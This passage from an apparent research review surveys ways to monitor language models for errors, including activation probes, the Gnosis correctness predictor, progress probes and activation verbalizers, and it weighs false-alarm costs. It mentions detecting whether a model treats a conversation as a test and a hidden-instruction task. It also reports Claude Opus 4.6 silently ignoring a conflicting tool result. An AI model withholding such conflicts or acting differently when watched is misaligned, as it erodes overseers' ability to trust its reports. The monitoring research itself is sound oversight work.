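The example detector's precision of 2.5% is far below even the lowest value in the table. At Phi-4's rates, acting on its alarms would correct about 33 wrong answers and make about 330 correct ones wrong. Those rates are uncertain because they come from at most 25 problems.

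The real break-even points may be higher, because a monitor would replace the model's own stated confidence rather than a figure of 95%. When Theron left Llama-3.1-8B's own figures in place, the model recovered from 13.4% of errors, compared with 10.6% after the high figures. Measuring the gain from 13.4% raises the model's break-even point from 56% to about 64%, if the loss stays the same. On the other hand, Theron used only problems that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and doubt might do less damage on easy ones.

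False alarms also accumulate within a solution. Theron calculates that if a monitor flags 5% of sound steps, a solution has a 77% chance of getting through its first five steps without a false alarm. If the monitor flags 37% of sound steps, the chance falls to about 10%.

### Cheap output signals on a consumer device

Without access to activations, a monitor can still use signals other than stated confidence. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) looked for such signals in a model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers run on users' devices. The developers' interface doesn't expose token probabilities, so any warning has to come from the text.

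Of 3,019 short answers that the model gave with high stated confidence, 2,161 were wrong. A classifier using 15 features visible to a user, including length, readability and hedging, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.55. On a broader set of factual questions, stated confidence averaged 98.8% and had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

In a further test, the model answered in free text, without a fixed output format. The table shows the AUROC of four signals.

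| Signal | Trivia questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Balance of hedging and checking phrases | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Only agreement among samples worked on both tasks. When Pandey and colleagues had the system decline to answer whenever the samples disagreed, the rate of confident, made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 43% to 83%. This method requires several generations per question and leaves more questions unanswered.

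Sampling can't expose an error that a model makes nearly every time. Qwen2.5 32B's miscounts of eleven-word lists were often like this, so its samples would mostly agree. In those cases, a count read from the activations would be more useful than another sample.

### Evidence for an explicit error signal

The strongest evidence that a model represents its own errors comes from the trivia experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, who probed the line break after each of Gemma 3 27B's answers. The model's own judgment of its answers can also be used to flag errors. Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, then rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, so about 84% of its rejections were correct. If only 1% of its answers had been wrong, the same rejection rates would mean that about 14% of its rejections were correct.

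A detected error is worth acting on only if the model can do better. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Stated confidence and token probabilities, even combined, could not predict which new answers would be right (AUROC 0.475), while the probe could to a limited extent (0.614). The probe did better on answers that the researchers had supplied in place of Gemma's own (0.813 to 0.858), and a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.774. A monitor might use a probe's score to decide whether to ask the model again or send the question elsewhere.

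Replacing the activations at the line break with an average had no effect on error detection, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. Detection in the middle layers was worse when the researchers disrupted both positions than when they disrupted only the answer token. A monitor could therefore read either position, but the answer token's activations are harder to interpret because that token also contains the answer.

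Other experiments test whether models act on internal confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with the option to abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, they subtracted the average activations for 25 low-confidence answers from the average for 25 high-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often.

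This shows that the direction affects behaviour, but it may not represent confidence alone. The researchers selected the two groups by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so the difference between the groups could partly encode the choice to abstain.

Neither series involved counting, copying or arithmetic. In the error-detection experiments, the researchers chose questions without written reasoning so that the model could not find its mistake by rechecking the steps. On arithmetic, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that small models compared written numbers instead of recalculating them, which gives little reason to expect the same signal after a carrying error. A direct test would be to repeat the trivia experiment with word lists of a fixed length, which a model sometimes counts correctly and sometimes doesn't.

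### A general predictor of correctness

A monitor can use a signal that the model itself doesn't use. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a system that learns to predict from activations whether the model's answer is right. Without changing the model, Gnosis takes the last layer's vectors and the attention patterns of all the heads, shrinks both to a fixed size, and combines them in a network of about 5 million parameters.

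Training requires questions with known answers but no human labelling. Ghasemabadi and Niu used about 14,000 mathematics problems, with two solutions to each, and 40,000 trivia questions. Generating the answers and training the predictor cost about $25 for the largest model.

On competition mathematics, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96 for three Qwen3 models and 0.85 for gpt-oss-20b. A probe that read only the final answer token of the smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.86, compared with 0.95 for Gnosis. On gpt-oss-20b, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro as an outside judge did better than Gnosis, scoring 0.92.

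Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds to judge an answer of either 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, while an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 930 and 2,465 milliseconds, respectively. Using Gnosis live may add overhead beyond those 25 milliseconds, because it needs attention patterns that fast implementations of attention avoid storing. For a text of 12,000 tokens, each pattern has 144 million entries.

Gnosis also gives early warnings. Although Ghasemabadi and Niu trained it only on complete answers, it came close to its best accuracy after reading 40% of an answer. After such a warning, an operator could stop the attempt or pass the question to a stronger model.

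An early warning may mean only that the question is hard. The mathematics test mixed problems from several competitions of different difficulty, so a probe that detected only which problems were harder would still predict many failures. None of the baselines used the question alone. Subhnil and colleagues' probe for correct final answers only narrowly beat a classifier using features of the text, which is a reason for caution here.

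Gnosis also works on larger models from the same family. A version trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 0.93 on the answers of the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model. The two models' vectors have different lengths, so the smaller model presumably had to read the larger one's answers. If so, most of the signal was available from the text. Transfer works less well between models that write in different styles, such as one that reasons at length and one that answers directly.

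### Progress probes trained on successes

Gnosis needs many wrong answers to learn from, and these may be scarce if a model rarely fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this problem by training only on successful runs. They studied π0.5, a model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. A linear probe reads what share of the task remains, and the monitor compares this with the share that should remain at time t:

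s = (predicted share remaining) − (1 − t/μ)

Here μ is the average length of a successful run. If a task normally takes 100 time steps, 40% of the task should remain after 60 steps. If the probe reads 70% at that point, the score is 0.3, meaning the robot is behind schedule.

In simulation, the probe separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.909, close to the 0.930 of a detector also trained on 300 failures. Each reading took 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 milliseconds for a large model that processes the robot's camera images. But the alarms often came late. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught 19% of failures by the halfway point of the run and 64% by the end.

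On a real robot arm, the monitor's AUROC for telling failed moments from successful ones was 0.78. On the task of pouring coffee beans without spilling any, the AUROC was only 0.26, which means the monitor tended to rate moments before the spill as more suspicious than those after it. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a spill changes too little of the image to affect the activations much. That can't be the whole explanation, because probes trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on this one. With only 20 runs per task, either number could be partly due to chance.

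The score has a weakness similar to the length problem in counting, because t/μ grows over time regardless of the probe's reading, so a run that takes far too long will eventually set off the alarm. A plain timer might catch some of the same failures, and Bhardwaj and colleagues did not include one as a baseline. The probe evidently adds something, because the same formula gave an AUROC of 0.93 with π0.5's activations in one comparison, but 0.61 to 0.88 with activations from three models not trained to control a robot.

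The approach should suit language models that copy or go through a list, because the correct progress at each item is easy to calculate. The rule would need one change, which is to flag deviations in both directions. Bhardwaj and colleagues ignore robots that are ahead of schedule, but a model that skips ten items is also ahead of schedule.

### Activations put into words

Instead of a score, a monitor could produce a description of what the model is representing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model for this. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector h and writes a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average of

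‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

A text that omits important information makes reconstruction harder. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries.

The resulting descriptions contain many false details. They might name a particular Korean king when the passage is only about his dynasty. Statements about the general theme and statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test with other methods.

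This is a poor fit for checking a procedure, where the difference between 49 and 50 matters even though the theme is the same. The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, and a small difference between two counts could easily be in the variance they miss. The verbalizer is also as large as the model it describes and writes a paragraph about each vector, so running it at every token would take far more compute than running the model.

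A monitor can use less compute by sampling only some of the tokens. To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 internally treated a conversation as a test, the researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens per conversation and flagged the conversation if any description indicated that it did. Two of 50 ordinary coding conversations were flagged, and both were about designing tests. A monitor that looks for descriptions of an error could likewise flag a conversation about errors.

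### Does the monitor need the original run?

All these designs read the activations of either the run they are judging or a model that rereads the text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reading the original run helps a monitor. In the main task, a user hinted at an answer, and a model then judged whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

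The monitor was a small set of extra weights that became active only after the model had answered, so it could read everything the model had computed without affecting it. The researchers trained one monitor on the original activations and others on activations from the same model after they had paraphrased the conversation, put it all into a single message, or added a system prompt. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run.

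For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with either the single message or the added system prompt, and 0.88 with the paraphrase. Across two tasks and up to four models, the original activations always had the highest average AUROC, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. The gap in probability between the model's two possible answers, which takes almost no computation, had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96.

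The advantage was often larger where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. In those cases, the probability gap became much less reliable, and its AUROC fell by up to 0.275. The monitor that used the original activations held up best.

In most cases, then, an operator could save the conversation and have the same model reread it later, without recording activations during the run. This would simplify audits but delay the alarm. Oldfield and colleagues used the same model throughout, so their results don't show that rereading the text with a different model would work as well.

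Their tasks were yielding to a user's hint and following an instruction hidden in a code submission, with one-token answers and no written reasoning. Procedures such as counting may depend more on the exact run than these tasks do. Llama-3.2-3B miscounted ten apples separated by spaces but counted them correctly when they were separated by commas, so a monitor that reads a reformatted list might observe a successful computation when the original one failed.

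### Why not use a program?

The main objection to this approach is that a program can count or add exactly. An operator who knows that a model has to count a list can count it in code and ignore the model's number.

A monitor matters when nobody has identified in advance that a task involves a procedure such as counting. A model asked to summarise a meeting may state how many people objected, which requires counting, and a model reviewing a contract may have to track which company owns an asset after several transfers. Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters whenever it continues text with fixed line widths, even when nobody has asked it to.

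Most detectors so far cannot do all that the reply requires of a monitor. A probe for the hundreds digit of a sum is useless without information about whether the model is adding and at which token the digit will appear. Gnosis needs no such information, but it was tested on final answers to explicit questions, not on numbers in the middle of a summary. A monitor could first look for signs that a procedure is active. Dunefsky and colleagues' probes for the end of a target length responded in several kinds of text, which suggests that this is possible.

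Giving the model a tool doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the model may not use the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had already worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a graph of influences between its features supported this.

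Those descriptions mentioned incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer, which was too late to prevent the report. The reported number was in fact right. An alarm based on this sign would have shown that the model and its tool disagreed, but not which of them was wrong.

Programs and monitors work better together. If an alarm sends the suspected step to a program instead of prompting the model to reconsider its answer, a false alarm causes only one unnecessary calculation and leaves the answer intact. The loss in the break-even formula then falls close to zero, and even one correct alarm in 40 can be worth acting on. In the example, about 3,760 short calculations would expose 95 errors. Models can drop items when they copy long lists into a tool, so the monitor should send the program the original text rather than the model's copy.
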